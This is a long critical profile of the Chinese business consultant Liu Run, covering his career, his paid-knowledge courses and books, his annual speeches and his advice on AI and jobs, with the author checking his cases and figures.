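# Liu Run (刘润): from Microsoft to business consulting and commentary in China

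## Education, Microsoft and the founding of Runmi Consulting

Liu Run (刘润) is a Chinese business consultant, author and speaker who worked at Microsoft before founding Runmi Consulting (润米咨询). He is not Rupert Hoogewerf, the British accountant who publishes the Hurun Rich List and whose Chinese name is Hu Run (胡润). The two names look alike in English and share the character 润.

Managers in China know Liu mostly for explaining changes in business in plain words and with many cases. His yearly speech is the most visible example. The October 2024 speech lasted four hours, and CBME, a trade fair for baby and maternity goods, adapted it for its own industry. *Liu Run's Annual Speech* (CBME, 2024) takes the troubles he listed, including pricing, fierce domestic competition, an ageing population and the difficulty of selling abroad, and covers remedies that baby-goods firms could use. A trade fair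 has its own reasons to borrow a famous name, but the choice suggests that its exhibitors recognised his.

Much of Liu's work belongs to what the Chinese call paid knowledge (知识付费), in which experts sell short courses, columns and talks directly to listeners and readers, without a university or employer in between. Dedao (得到), an app that the former television producer Luo Zhenyu founded in 2016, sells audio courses and columns of this kind. Writers and companies also use official accounts (公众号) on WeChat, the messaging app that most people in China use every day, to send articles to followers. Following an account is free, and readers forward the articles they like to friends and group chats. The owner can therefore build an audience and later sell them courses, books or tickets.

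The trade can draw people out of secure jobs. The business scholar Xiang Shuai taught at Peking University's management school from 2010 to 2018, then left to become an entrepreneur and media figure. The introduction to Reading the China Dream's *Xiang Shai's 2023 Wealth Forecast* lists books, online courses, lectures and consulting as sources of income for someone in her position. Liu earns money in much the same ways, though he came to the work from a company. Business schools noticed the topic, and perhaps the competition. In June 2019, the Fudan University School of Management's magazine, *复旦大学管理学院院刊*, carried an article on how to regard business education in the age of paid knowledge.

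### Degree and Microsoft years

According to most biographical notes, Liu studied mathematics at Nanjing University, joined Microsoft in 1999, became director of strategic partnerships (战略合作总监) and left in 2013.

Outside reporting supports the outline of this story but few of its details. *Taxi driver with a head for business* (Chen, 2006), a report in the newspaper China Daily, calls Liu a "Microsoft executive", which places him at the company about halfway through the period in the notes. This is decent evidence because the article is about somebody else and Chen had no reason to flatter Liu. Chen gives no job title, degree or starting date. The next evidence is from fifteen years later, when *刘润年度演讲* (2021), a report by the news site Huanqiu (环球网) on Liu's first annual speech, introduced him as the founder of Runmi. This evidence is weaker than Chen's because the report reads like event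 publicity, describing an audience that goes from one climax to the next over five hours, and its description of Liu may well have come from the organisers.

Liu was at Microsoft in April 2006 and had his own consultancy by October 2021. The mathematics degree, the 1999 start, the director's title and the 2013 departure remain unconfirmed. Neither report contradicts these claims, which are unremarkable for someone with his career.

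A director of strategic partnerships at a software company typically negotiates and manages agreements with the outside organisations that matter most to the company, such as manufacturers that install its software on their machines or firms that resell it. "Strategic" refers to the importance of these partners, not to a role in setting the company's strategy. At Microsoft, a director normally ranks below general managers and vice-presidents, so if the notes have Liu's title right, he held a responsible post some way below the top.

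Chen's article does not make clear how many people Liu managed, either. In its first sentence, a taxi driver lectures Liu "and his employees", but the article later refers to the same listeners as his colleagues.

### The taxi driver's lesson

That lecture began with a post on Liu's personal blog about a cab ride in Shanghai. The driver, Zang Qin, then 42, had talked to him in detail about the cost of running a taxi, his customers and the market. Liu wrote that Zang talked like an expert in cost control and analysed customers by doing what MBA professors call putting yourself in other people's shoes. Liu then persuaded him to speak at Microsoft, where applause interrupted the 45-minute talk eight times. By the time Chen interviewed Zang, a Shanghai Television programme whose other guests were all very rich had also booked him.

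Zang's income had impressed everyone. He made about 8,000 yuan a month (US$1,000 at the time) and had done so for six or seven years. Other drivers, with the same kind of car on the same streets, usually made 2,000 to 3,000 yuan working 16-hour days.

Zang explained that he had studied the business for 17 years and had found many small savings. For example, a driver who stops for dinner gives up the fares he would have earned in that time, which economists call an opportunity cost. If he eats during the slowest part of the evening, he gives up very little. Zang reckoned that timing dinner well could make a difference of several hundred yuan a month, and that a driver with ten such habits could earn a lot more.

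Zang made 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a month more than an ordinary driver, so ten habits would have to bring in 500 to 600 yuan each, which roughly fits "several hundred". His other habits included looking after the car, which saved on repairs, and following the traffic news, which reduced his time in jams. He also found out about exhibitions and other events that would produce passengers, and tried to judge which people were likely to be going a long way. But Chen's report gives a figure only for dinner, so the total is plausible but unconfirmed.

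Other drivers doubted the figure. Yi Zhaolian, who drove for Qiangsheng, the city's largest fleet, still could not believe the 8,000 yuan and knew of nobody else who made as much. Chen cites no pay record. Zang's company had no passenger complaints against him on file, which is evidence about his conduct but not his earnings.

Some residents also thought it unethical, even immoral, for Zang to pick out long-distance passengers. They had a point, because if every driver did this, people with short journeys would wait longer. Zang replied that he followed the law of economics and broke no regulations, and that he would always give priority to an elderly or disabled person. Gu Jun, a sociologist at Shanghai University, defended him, arguing that business is not charity and that the critics were putting too much social responsibility on one individual.

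Gu Xiaoming, a professor of history and management at Fudan University who also taught on its MBA, made the comment that bears most on Liu's later career. He thought the case challenged the way business schools teach, since it showed an ordinary person reasoning at the level of an MBA. He also thought a taxi driver's street wisdom would be of no use for complicated strategy. This seems right, because Zang made small decisions many times a day and could soon see whether a change had worked, while a company deciding whether to enter a foreign market may get one attempt and wait years for the result.

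Liu still builds his talks as he did the taxi story, starting with a small scene and using a price to reach a general rule. His own text of the 2024 speech opens with five women who bought a light-box advertisement in the Guangzhou metro for a colleague's birthday. Liu visited the general manager of the metro's advertising company, who told him that five days cost an individual a few hundred yuan, which barely covered the company's costs. Liu attributed the low price to firms cutting advertising before research or wages in a bad year. His evidence is better than in the taxi story, because he also showed spending figures for the first half of 2024, in which most kinds of outdoor advertising had declined.

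### What Runmi does

In the 2021 speech, Liu described Runmi's work in terms taken from Darwin. He said the two most important things the firm does each year are thinking and searching. It thinks about natural selection (天择), by which he means the complicated conditions that decide which businesses survive. He compared these conditions to new exam questions set by God. Runmi tries them, solves the simple ones and puts the hard ones aside. It also searches through what he calls competition among living things (物竞), meaning the enormous number of methods that businesses try, to find the ones that turned out right.

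In plainer terms, Runmi studies what other companies have done and collects what worked. That would explain how the consultancy fits with the speech and the books, since the same case can be used for both clients and audiences. The approach has a weakness that the speech came close to acknowledging. Huanqiu's summary of the speech includes a remark by Pony Ma, the co-founder of Tencent, that his early days in business were 70 per cent luck. If luck matters that much, a search for methods that succeeded will turn up lucky firms as well as well-run ones, and a client gains nothing by copying the lucky ones.

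Huanqiu's account describes an outlook but gives no founding date, fees or list of services, so readers cannot tell from it what a company receives when it hires Runmi.

Runmi's client work is also poorly documented. Notes on Liu often list the appliance maker Haier, the search company Baidu and the shipping group COSCO as clients, but do not give the period, task or result of the work. Liu may well have worked for all three, and a long engagement with any of these large, demanding companies would be good evidence of Runmi's standing. But a company could be on the list because Liu advised its chief executive for a year or because he gave its sales staff one afternoon's talk.

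Liu's dealings with individuals are easier to follow. He runs an online member community, Evolution Island (进化岛). A post from his own account, republished by the portal Sina (新浪网) as *九周年特辑* (2026), marked the community's ninth anniversary in June 2026, which dates its start to about mid-2017. For the anniversary he offered a livestream on how ordinary people can evolve in the age of AI, a topic for individuals rather than company boards. According to a weekly bulletin from the community's account, Sina's *进化岛周报* (2026), members in one week of July received Liu's observations on an AI conference and his advice on making a product's selling points visible. They also read books together and compared their attempts to put AI to practical use. Both posts are publicity, so they are good evidence of what Liu offers but not of its value to members.

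## The Dedao course, the books and the WeChat account

Liu became widely known through "5 Minutes of Business School" (5分钟商学院), an audio course on Dedao, an app called iGet in English. A year's subscription cost 199 yuan (about US$30), the usual price for a course on the app. Notes on Liu generally date the first lesson to September 2016, four months after Dedao opened, and mention a second season, built around practical cases, from the following autumn. The course was certainly on sale by December 2017, when a satisfied Dedao customer recommended it in RADII's *"Paid Knowledge" App iGet Shows Another Side of the Chinese Internet* (2017). The article misnames him "He Run" and calls him China's "most expensive business consultant". It doesn't give his fee, and the quotation marks suggest that the phrase was a slogan.

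Each lesson explained one business idea in about five minutes. If Liu recorded one every weekday, a year of the course had about 260 lessons, at less than 0.80 yuan each, and less than 22 hours of teaching. The book version has four volumes, on business, management, personal skills and tools, so an equal split would have given each subject five or six hours.

### How well the course sold

RADII puts the audience of each Dedao course in the tens of thousands. For Liu, that would mean annual sales of 2 million to 20 million yuan before the app took its share.

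Dedao's own totals narrow the range a little. In early 2018, Huanqiu (环球网) reported that the app had sold 2.45 million column subscriptions in less than two years. More than 230,000 of these were for its largest column, an economics course by Xue Zhaofeng of Peking University. Liu's course was therefore smaller, but it is unclear by how much. Dedao had 31 columnists and 13 premium-course authors in December 2017. Excluding Xue's course, the other authors averaged roughly 50,000 subscriptions each, worth about 10 million yuan at full price.

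This is only an average, and a few famous people usually earn much of the money in a trade like this. Liu may have been one of them, since RADII's writer picked him out from a long list. The total may also count a renewal as a second subscription.

Still, 50,000 is believable for an established author. According to *The price of knowledge* (Xing, 2017), in May 2017 the phone maker Luo Yonghao had more than 30,000 subscribers paying 199 yuan for his start-up advice, though the subscription had just begun. Zhang Xiaoyu, a former Goldman Sachs analyst with a newsletter on the history of big companies, passed 8,000 subscribers within a month.

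The estimated value of Dedao's parent company later fell sharply, which gave an author who relied on the app good reason to build channels of his own. In October 2019, when its plans for a stock market listing were in the news, a conservative estimate valued the parent at more than 30 billion yuan. It filed for a listing in Shenzhen the next year with a prospectus that valued it at 4 billion yuan, according to Wency Chen's *Online education platform Siwei Zaowu files for ChiNext IPO*. Dedao then had about 3.5 million monthly active users.

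### A mouse, a jar and a towel

Liu and You (2023), an article credited to Liu and a staff writer, You An (尤安), shows how Liu typically draws advice from a story. It is longer than a Dedao lesson and is about whether company founders should turn themselves into an "IP", a question many of them were asking. IP stands for intellectual property, but in Chinese business slang it means any character or personality that people like enough to buy things because of it.

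The article begins with a fashion designer who registers a trademark and puts it on a dress. Nobody will pay extra for the dress, because nobody cares about the name yet. For the same reason, someone who draws a cute mouse and redraws it a hundred times cannot charge what Disney charges for Mickey.

This leads to the concept of the jar (罐子). A new trademark or cartoon is an empty jar. Its owner first has to put in affection and trust, earned by making things people enjoy, before taking out the money those people later spend on T-shirts, dolls and hotel rooms.

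Liu and You use Disney as their evidence. Mickey Mouse appeared in 1928, and his first licence brought in $300. By 2021 the character had brought in at least $80.3 billion. Disney also set aside $33 billion for new content in a single year, which Liu and You treat as continued investment.

The advice is about price, and the example is a hypothetical film star who sells towels. At 40 yuan, fans buy the towels, use them, come back for more and tell their friends. At 400 yuan, they might buy one as a souvenir. At 4,000 yuan, they feel exploited and start to complain in public. Charging 40 yuan lets the star live on the interest from the fans' goodwill, while charging 4,000 spends the principal and may destroy that goodwill altogether.

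This is sensible advice for someone with young fans and a long career ahead. But Liu and You have no sales figures for towels, and at 400 yuan the star needs only a tenth as many buyers to earn the same revenue. Luxury brands have also charged very high prices for decades without damaging their reputations. The right price depends on who the buyers are, which the jar doesn't help to identify.

The Disney evidence has problems too. The $33 billion covered the whole company, including the rights to broadcast sport, so comparing it with Mickey's earnings makes little sense. Liu and You also write that the first licensee printed Mickey on hotel writing desks. Walt Disney said that a man hung around his New York hotel with $300, wanting to put Mickey on the paper writing tablets that children used at school. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument, but managers collect cases like this to repeat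 at work.

### Who writes the articles

The credits at the top of the Mickey article list Liu for the views (观点), You An as lead writer (主笔) and Huang Jing (黄静) as editor (责编). So the opinions are Liu's, but You An wrote most of the sentences, even though the text is in the first person and offers to share "my" thinking with the reader. The credits don't show who thought of Disney or who looked up the numbers.

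Liu's team is more open about shared writing than most; politicians, for example, rarely name their speechwriters. The arrangement is also practical, because a WeChat subscription account can normally send its followers one batch of articles a day, and Liu could hardly fill that slot alone while also consulting, lecturing and travelling. An article under his name is therefore best read as the work of a small editorial office whose conclusions he endorses. A well-chosen case is some evidence of the office's skill, but weaker evidence of Liu's own.

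Readers need to take more care with copies of the articles. One reposting site's version of the Mickey piece opens with several unrelated lines about whether AI will take people's jobs, probably added to attract clicks.

Members of Evolution Island can more easily tell Liu's words from those of Runmi's staff. Sina's *从AI产品失败经验谈创业应先找问题再寻工具* (2026), a daily lesson on why a product failed, opens with a short quotation from Liu, followed by a separately labelled commentary by a Runmi employee. She signs herself 小师妹 ("little sister"), a term from martial-arts novels for a master's junior female pupil.

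The WeChat account earns money partly by selling Liu's other products. In June 2026, for example, it sent followers a poster offering new Evolution Island members 50 yuan off. In the Mickey article's terms, the free articles fill the jar that the memberships empty. Outsiders cannot easily measure the account's readership because WeChat doesn't show exact read counts above 100,000.

### The books and "underlying logic"

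A five-minute script fills two or three printed pages, so the Dedao lessons needed little rebuilding to become short chapters. Liu's main titles since then are:

- 《5分钟商学院》 (5 Minutes of Business School), 2018, in four volumes
- 《新零售》 (New Retail), 2018
- 《商业简史》 (A Brief History of Business), 2020
- 《底层逻辑》 (Underlying Logic), 2021
- 《底层逻辑2》 (Underlying Logic 2), 2022

Liu uses "underlying logic" to mean what different cases have in common and what stays the same when circumstances change. In his account, a working method combines this logic with the circumstances of the moment. When customers move online, for example, a shopkeeper needs to understand why the old method worked in order to work out a new one.

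In a passage of the book reproduced on Goodreads, Liu cites Sunzi's view in *The Art of War* that a good commander looks for victory in the situation (势) and does not demand it from his men. For a company, Liu explains, the situation means strategic momentum, better technology, a better business model and greater efficiency. Not demanding victory from the men means putting the right people in the right jobs and giving them power and reward to match their responsibilities.

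A manager whose sales are falling can apply this idea by looking at the product, the business model and the bonus scheme before blaming the sales staff. It also implies that replacing the staff and changing nothing else will not bring sales back. Somebody could test that prediction, and it would sometimes be wrong, because some sales teams are bad.

The principle is much weaker as an explanation of why companies succeed. Technology, business model, efficiency, people and incentives cover nearly everything a company can do well, so it is always possible to say afterward that a winner had the situation on its side and a loser did not. To test the principle, someone would have to rate companies on these points before their results were known. Without such a test, it mostly restates each case in grander words. The jar is slightly easier to test, since it at least implies that fans who pay 4,000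 yuan for a towel will not buy a second one.

### What Evolution Island members get

Sina's copy of the June 2026 anniversary post lists one week's content in full. Between 1 and 7 June, Liu posted seven daily lessons, which drew on a trip to Singapore, and answered four members' questions. Members also got a book club video, five posts on practical uses of AI, essays by guest experts and a digest of other members' writing. Much of this comes from people other than Liu, which keeps the community busy when he is away.

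Little sister ranks the lessons by their combined number of readers, likes, comments and shares. The week's top lesson, on how supermarkets are recovering, scored 2,282. Because that total includes more than readers, fewer than 2,282 people had read the lesson when she counted. Membership may be much larger, as many people pay for things they do not open, but the active audience looks much smaller than that of a typical Dedao course in 2017.

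The second most popular lesson began at the rooftop pool of the Marina Bay Sands hotel. Liu argued that spending 10 or 20 per cent more on details brings almost nothing, because the public does not notice. Spending 100 times as much, as the YouTube star MrBeast does, can create a spectacle and get 10,000 times the attention. Little sister adds that attention grows exponentially.

Taken literally, Liu's numbers fit an exponential curve. On that curve, 20 per cent more spending brings about 2 per cent more attention, much as he says. But ten times the spending brings only about 2.3 times the attention, so a company that follows the advice halfway gets far less attention for its money than one that ignores it. Few companies can multiply a budget by 100, and those that tried and failed are too obscure to be used as examples in a lesson.

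Liu's answers to members vary in usefulness, at least in little sister's one-sentence summaries. Someone asked how to attract customers to a reading room for primary-school children. Liu replied that the hard part was designing something that met the parents' needs, not finding traffic. The owner could act on that by talking to parents. A mid-level finance manager with 20 years' experience asked how to update his knowledge, and Liu compared his position to the video game Age of Empires, in which players uncover the map before settling on a strategy. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not tell the manager where to look first.

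### The dispute over paid knowledge

Five-minute lessons risk being shallow. In *听书* (2019), an article on audiobooks in the magazine Xinmin Weekly (新民周刊), He Yingyu writes that Luo Zhenyu's programmes appeal to busy people because he has read the book for them and they can take it in within minutes. He Yingyu adds that this works only if Luo has understood the book and can explain it in so short a time. The same condition applies to Liu, and listeners can't easily check whether he meets it, because those who need a lesson usually don't know the subject well enough to judge it.

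Luo's answer is that professionals do this better than amateurs. In remarks reported by Huanqiu, he said that delivering knowledge is a craft, and that people get good at a craft by doing it for a living. Dedao therefore launches a course only when it is confident that the teacher will earn a respectable income within a year. This discourages careless work, because a teacher who lives on subscriptions has a reputation to protect. But it also selects for courses that sell, and a pleasant course can sell well without teaching much.

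Luo also rejects the term "paid knowledge". To him it suggests charging for what used to be free, which would make knowledge more expensive when commerce ought to make things cheaper. He prefers "knowledge services" (知识服务) because he thinks Dedao lowers the cost of getting knowledge to people, and he cites Xue's 230,000 subscribers as proof. Liu makes much the same case for his own work. When a reader in Qingdao asked him to hold an in-person meeting there, he replied that good business means helping more people at lower cost, and that this is why the WeChat account and Evolution Island exist.

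They are right that the course was cheap. A year of it cost less than many business textbooks, and a small shopkeeper would never have hired Liu. But Xue's figure only counts the people who bought the course, and doesn't measure whether they learned anything. Dedao could have made a stronger case with the share who finished it, or with a test of what they remembered six months later. Business school students also get exams, classmates and a teacher who corrects them, so the course differs from business school in more than price.

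The ideas lose even more detail when other outlets republish them. In November 2026, Sina reprinted a "daily quote" from i黑马, a media outlet for entrepreneurs, in which Liu advises founders to love their users' needs, not their own products. He says people don't buy a product so much as hire it to solve a problem. The American management scholar Clayton Christensen made that idea famous years earlier, with detailed research on why people buy milkshakes. The quote omits both Christensen and his research. i黑马 may be more responsible for that than Liu, but a founder who reads only the quote gets the conclusion without the research that would show when it applies.

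Critics in China also accuse the trade of selling anxiety (贩卖焦虑), meaning it frightens people about falling behind and then offers them a course. Some of the publicity fits this description. Xing quotes the preface to a book by Luo, which tells readers they must change how they think to keep up with the times. The Evolution Island post addresses people with difficult teams or no clear direction in life, and describes ever-improving understanding as the strongest armour in an uncertain age.

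The same post also tells members to explore steadily instead of worrying blindly, but worry is not always foolish. A finance manager whose skills are going out of date would be worse off ignoring the problem. He needs a subscription that helps him choose what to learn, and he could judge it fairly after a few months by asking what he does differently at work.

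## The annual speeches and what he says about AI

Liu gave his first annual speech on 30 October 2021 at the Himalayas Center in Shanghai, and talked for about five hours. The fourth was on 26 October 2024 and the fifth on 25 October 2025. All three fell on the last Saturday of October. In 2023 Liu proposed making that weekend an "annual strategic planning day" for company founders, who are usually too busy in November and December to think about the year ahead. On this pattern a sixth speech would have fallen on 31 October 2026, but no report of one had turned up by early December.

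He puts a lot of work into the speeches. According to his text of the 2024 speech, he took more than a million characters of notes during a year of company visits, then shut himself away in Shanghai for a month, seeing no clients and leaving Runmi to run without him. He also spent six hours delivering meals for Meituan, a food delivery platform. He had 47 minutes for his first two orders, but his phone's directions led him to a locked gate, he went up the wrong tower, and the second customer's meal arrived three minutes late. His instructor, who could carry seven orders at once, explained that a good courier knows the map well enough to accept or refuse an order without stopping. Liu had learned much the same lesson from the Shanghai taxi driver, but this time he tried the job himself.

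Anyone can watch the 2024 speech free on Liu's WeChat video channel, and he promised to post the full text and slides right afterward so that managers could use them in their own meetings. He also used the speech to advertise a two-day strategy session for founders and research trips with him to Vietnam, Indonesia, the United States, Singapore, London and Kenya. He thanked his partners without naming them. One passage, in which he designs a record sleeve with Tencent's advertising software, looks very much like a sponsored segment.

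### The evolution argument

In his 2021 speech, Liu explained the idea behind the series title, "The Power of Evolution". According to Huanqiu, he began with two stories from the pandemic. Chips had become so scarce that robbers were stealing them instead of gold, while a 19-year-old student had made 5 million yuan in six months by selling to foreign customers on livestreams. The same conditions had hurt one trade and helped another. Liu concluded that the companies that survive are the best adapted, not necessarily the strongest or cleverest. Because nobody can predict what will work, he recommended Runmi's own method of searching a huge number of attempts for the ones that succeed.

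In nature, though, an animal with a bad variation dies, and only the species benefits from the experiment. A company has to survive its own experiments, so Liu's advice works best when each attempt is cheap and the result comes quickly.

One of his own cases from 2024 shows this. Yuehui, a chicken processor in Henan, pays its workers 50 yuan for every suggestion about reducing waste, useful or not. One worker suggested disposable mats, which cut the time to clean a table from four minutes to one. Another suggested buying fresh chicken instead of frozen, which cut the money tied up in stock from 27 million yuan to 1.7 million. Yuehui now pays more than 1 million yuan a year for at least 20,000 suggestions, and says it saved over 10 million yuan in 2023. On those figures, each suggestion saves about 500 yuan on average, before the cost of carrying it out.

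Restaurants are the opposite case. Liu quoted an investor, Qing Yong, who said that more than 3 million of China's roughly 8 million restaurants had closed in the past year, while over 4 million had opened. Diners may well eat better as a result of this experimenting, but the owners of the closed restaurants bore the losses.

Liu's examples leave out such losses. He told the 2024 audience that he looks for people who have already "handed in their papers", but he named no company that had tried one of the same remedies and failed. A listener therefore can't tell whether a remedy works half the time or one time in fifty, which a founder needs to know before paying to try it.

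In his 2021 speech, Liu said that the chip shortage might last until 2023. That was roughly right for carmakers, who were still short of some chips in 2023, but wrong for phones and computers, where the shortage had become a glut by the second half of 2022. The forecast was common at the time, and Intel's chief executive had said much the same a few days earlier.

The other claim, that China's cross-border trade in the first quarter of 2021 was up 300 per cent on 2019, is wrong if it means foreign trade as a whole. Chinese customs figures put goods trade at 7.01 trillion yuan in the first quarter of 2019 and 8.47 trillion two years later, a rise of about 21 per cent. Liu may have meant online trade, since his example was a livestreamer. Customs reported that online trade grew 46.5 per cent between the first quarters of 2020 and 2021. For a 300 per cent rise over two years, it would also have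 had to grow by more than 170 per cent between the first quarters of 2019 and 2020, even though the pandemic shut much of China in early 2020. Perhaps the figure came from a single platform and that detail was lost before Huanqiu reported it.

### The Guangzhou metro case

By 2024 Liu thought his audience had less use for trends. His first three speeches had each paired a trend with an opportunity. The 2022 trend was data as a new factor of production, and the 2023 trend was Chinese firms going abroad to escape competition at home. The fourth speech, whose theme CBME translates as "Flowers Will Always Bloom", paired problems with solutions. Its fullest example is the opening case, in which five women bought a metro light box for a colleague's birthday.

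When companies cut advertising in a bad year, they keep ads that bring immediate sales and drop ads that slowly build a brand. Metro ads are mostly the second kind. Adding a QR code would not help much, because few people stop to scan one on the way to a train.

Yu Xiaofeng, who runs the metro's advertising company, responded by letting individuals buy space cheaply. A young law blogger bought an ad box to pose the riddle "What can't you eat for breakfast?" (the answer is lunch and dinner) and left no contact details. A father and his two children used an ad to celebrate the children's mother's birthday. A young man advertised himself, received many WeChat messages within two days and found a job.

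Yu reasoned that passengers had stopped looking at the walls. If one or two light boxes in every ten hold something odd or touching, people glance along the whole row as they would scroll through short videos, and the other boxes become more valuable to companies. Liu calls this raising the "heads-up rate" (抬头率). He added that metro advertising revenue had fallen across the industry in the first half of 2024, while Guangzhou's had grown. He concludes that a company in trouble should keep trying things until something works.

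Yu's idea is clever and probably cheap. If all ten boxes would otherwise have sold at the normal price, giving up one or two means the rest must earn 11 to 25 per cent more to make up for it. In a slump, some boxes would have stood empty anyway, so giving them up costs much less.

It is hard to tell from Liu's account whether the scheme worked. He doesn't say how much Guangzhou's revenue grew or how many passengers looked up. The scheme only began that year, and the birthday party was in July, after the half-year in which revenue grew. New stations or a few large contracts could also explain the growth. Yu could test the scheme by putting personal advertisements in only some stations and comparing what companies will pay in those stations and the others.

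### The wildebeest speech

In his 2025 annual speech, Liu advised people to move. *When wildebeest crosses the Mara River* (2025), a blog post by a business consultant who watched the speech online, summarises it in detail. The blogger mixes personal opinions into the summary, so it is more reliable on the cases than on Liu's exact words.

Liu argued that laziness can't explain why so many companies are complaining at once, and that the ground they live on has dried up. He said that the average life of a restaurant had fallen from over two years to 15 months, and that births in China had halved between 2016 and 2023. (Births rose a little in 2024, and that figure was available well before the speech.) He compared companies seeking a way out to the wildebeest of the Serengeti, which must cross a river full of crocodiles to reach fresh grass.

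He described six such "great migrations": shifts in product categories, in what customers value, and in business models, and moves abroad, into AI, and toward the needs of China's 300 million older people. The business-model case is the most persuasive. AirBuggy, a Japanese pram maker, was selling in a country with fewer than 700,000 births a year and 15.9 million pets. It decided that its real skill was designing things for people to push their loved ones around in. It now sells pet strollers for US$600, and they outsell its prams on Korean shopping sites.

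The Egyptian case is weaker, at least as the blogger tells it. As evidence that Chinese companies now manufacture in Egypt, the blogger cites China's 2024 exports there of US$17.6 billion of goods, including US$6.9 billion of machinery and electrical products. Some of those products may have gone into Chinese-owned factories, but others were surely phones and air conditioners for Egyptian homes.

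The comparison with wildebeest is misleading about risk. Ecologists who counted carcasses in the Mara found that about 6,000 wildebeest drown in a typical year, from a herd of more than a million. If over a third of restaurants close in a year, a founder who moves into catering takes a far bigger risk than a wildebeest does. The animals also know roughly where the grass is, because they or their neighbours grazed there the year before.

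A year earlier, in 2024, Liu had used examples from nature to give the opposite advice. He praised a Colombian river plant that glues itself to the rock and lives on very little, as a model for companies that should stay in business on thin profits, and a snow lotus that waits out bad weather before it flowers. A founder with falling sales can't use biology to decide whether to copy the plant or the wildebeest. Liu partly acknowledged this difficulty in 2025 when he said that the world's 4 million species have 4 million ways of surviving.

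### AI and jobs

Liu began the AI passage of his 2024 speech with taxis, the subject of one of his best stories. Baidu's driverless cabs had spread through Wuhan that summer, charging as little as 4 yuan for 10 kilometres. Liu showed a petition in which a taxi company said its industry was close to death.

He compared the drivers with the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed 60 stocking frames in Nottingham in 1811, and asked his audience which side they were on. Then he asked them to choose between two identical pairs of socks, one handmade for 99 yuan and one machine-made for 9.9. Most people would buy the cheaper pair. In his view, consumers decide what happens to a technology, rather than inventors or workers, and they nearly always choose to pay less.

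This explains well why handmade socks lost, but it fits driverless taxis less well, because a city government decides whether they may operate. It also does not cover what the losers should get. For them, Liu proposed redistribution. If an innovator earns an extra 100 yuan from a new technology, he said, society should take 20 or 30 of it for the people the technology has hurt. He did not say who would collect the money or how anyone would identify those people. Still, he was speaking to business owners, who would presumably be paying.

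His best-known line about AI is more comforting. He said he did not know whether AI would replace us in ten years, but that the people who would replace us tomorrow were those who used AI better than we do. This is sensible advice for an office worker. But earlier in the same speech, Liu had praised Westwell, a Shanghai company whose driverless truck moves containers around ports. A British port needs five drivers to keep one ordinary truck running around the clock, at more than £400,000 a year, while the driverless truck costs about £300,000 to buy. Those five drivers would lose their jobs to the truck however well they used AI. Liu would probably reply that ports struggle to find drivers anyway, as he has said, but he could not say the same of taxis.

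In 2025, by the blogger's account, he described AI as a new kind of colleague that takes over dull work such as reports and tables, so that people move from doing tasks to assigning them. Sina's copy of the July 2026 bulletin includes a note on his conversation with the investor Kai-Fu Lee (李开复). According to the note, AI cannot bear responsibility, so a person must answer for the results, and someone who can manage AI workers is worth more than someone who can write code. It is unclear from the note which of the two men said this. Even if such managers are worth more, most members of a team cannot move into that job if one manager can direct AI that does the whole team's work.

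Liu says little about safety or regulation; in 2024 he asked who is liable when a driverless taxi crashes, then moved on without answering.

### Advice to firms about AI

Most of what Liu says about AI is practical. In 2024, after a trip to Silicon Valley, he listed ten ways to embrace it, grouped into three levels. Amateurs read the news, start using the tools and try them on more and more tasks. Professionals, his term for founders who want to build a business on AI, learn the basic principles and understand robots and other machines that sense and act. They also install a model of their own, train one on their own data, and look for a solution to a particular problem. Masters build large models or look for a better approach altogether.

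The middle of the ladder is the most useful part. Liu said that asking an AI expert how to change your industry is like asking an electrician which lights will improve your restaurant's business. The owner has to work that out. His example was Hengyi, a maker of synthetic fibre whose workers used to inspect every spool with a bright torch for broken threads and uneven colour. A camera system now checks every five seconds and, he said, finds faults more accurately than the workers did. Hengyi started with a tedious problem it understood well, and AI happened to suit that problem.

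The order of the steps is less convincing. Few companies need to install or train a model before they look for a solution, and a founder who followed the list in order could spend months doing so before asking what the model was for. Some of the advice also dated quickly. Most models answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.8, which Liu presented as an opening for people who could sell mathematical data, but that mistake did not last long.

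Liu's view of data has been consistent since the 2022 speech. In a July 2026 lesson for Evolution Island members, he compared data to oil, described AI as the means of using it, and took most of his examples from the weather. Makers of down jackets use forecasts to plan for a cold winter, flower shippers in Yunnan use them to decide how much ice to pack, and the coffee chain Luckin sends out delivery coupons when it rains. A Runmi employee who summarised the lesson concluded that the real value lies in private data that rivals cannot get. Weather data is available to every coffee chain, though, so Luckin's advantage, if it has one, comes from combining the forecast with its own records of what customers buy on wet days.

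Liu visited the World AI Conference the same week and came away optimistic about China. Chinese speakers call a foreign hold over a vital technology "gripping the neck" (卡脖子), and the staff summary describes the AI industry as "all neck", meaning that it is vulnerable to such control almost everywhere. For example, other countries can withhold graphics chips. Liu saw China's concentration of talented engineers as its answer, because they can combine models with practical engineering to build agents, programs that carry out a whole task with little supervision. Good engineers can get more out of scarce chips but can't fully replace them, and the notice about the lesson is too short to show whether Liu addressed this.

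He mostly advises individuals to be curious. In June 2026 a member asked about the constant release of new AI drawing tools. According to Sina's copy of the anniversary post, Liu said that keeping up with them was hard and that learning to write good prompts mattered more. This is reasonable, since a clear description of what you want carries over from one tool to the next.

In September 2026, Liu published an article on the portal NetEase titled 所有颠覆世界的科技，都曾是"伟大的孤儿" ("Every world-changing technology was once a 'great orphan'"). He asked why AI, which had amazed everyone in early 2023, had not greatly changed world GDP by 2026. He argued that a powerful invention needs a partner before it can have a large effect. Factory owners first put electric motors where the steam engine had been and kept the long overhead shaft that drove every machine. They saw the benefits only when small motors gave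 each machine its own power and they could rearrange the whole factory. Liu said that computers similarly needed the internet, and that AI's partner is AI coding.

The part about factories is good history. The economic historian Paul David made the comparison between electric motors and computers famous in 1990, and American factories did see their big gains in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations. The article's other claim, that world GDP fell between 1881 and the 1970s, is badly wrong. By the usual estimates, GDP rose more than tenfold. Liu may have been talking about slow productivity growth and been misquoted.

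Pairing AI with AI coding is also odd, since coding is one of the things AI does. The comparison works better if the small motor stands for cheap software. When a program costs almost nothing to write, a company can have one made for each awkward step in its work, instead of changing the work to fit a large system it bought years ago. That would be a real change, and a manager could test it by redesigning one process from the beginning and seeing whether it gets faster.

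The article doesn't develop the idea that far. After naming AI coding, it becomes an advertisement for a three-day course in Beijing in October on where a company should apply AI first. Liu is one of the teachers.
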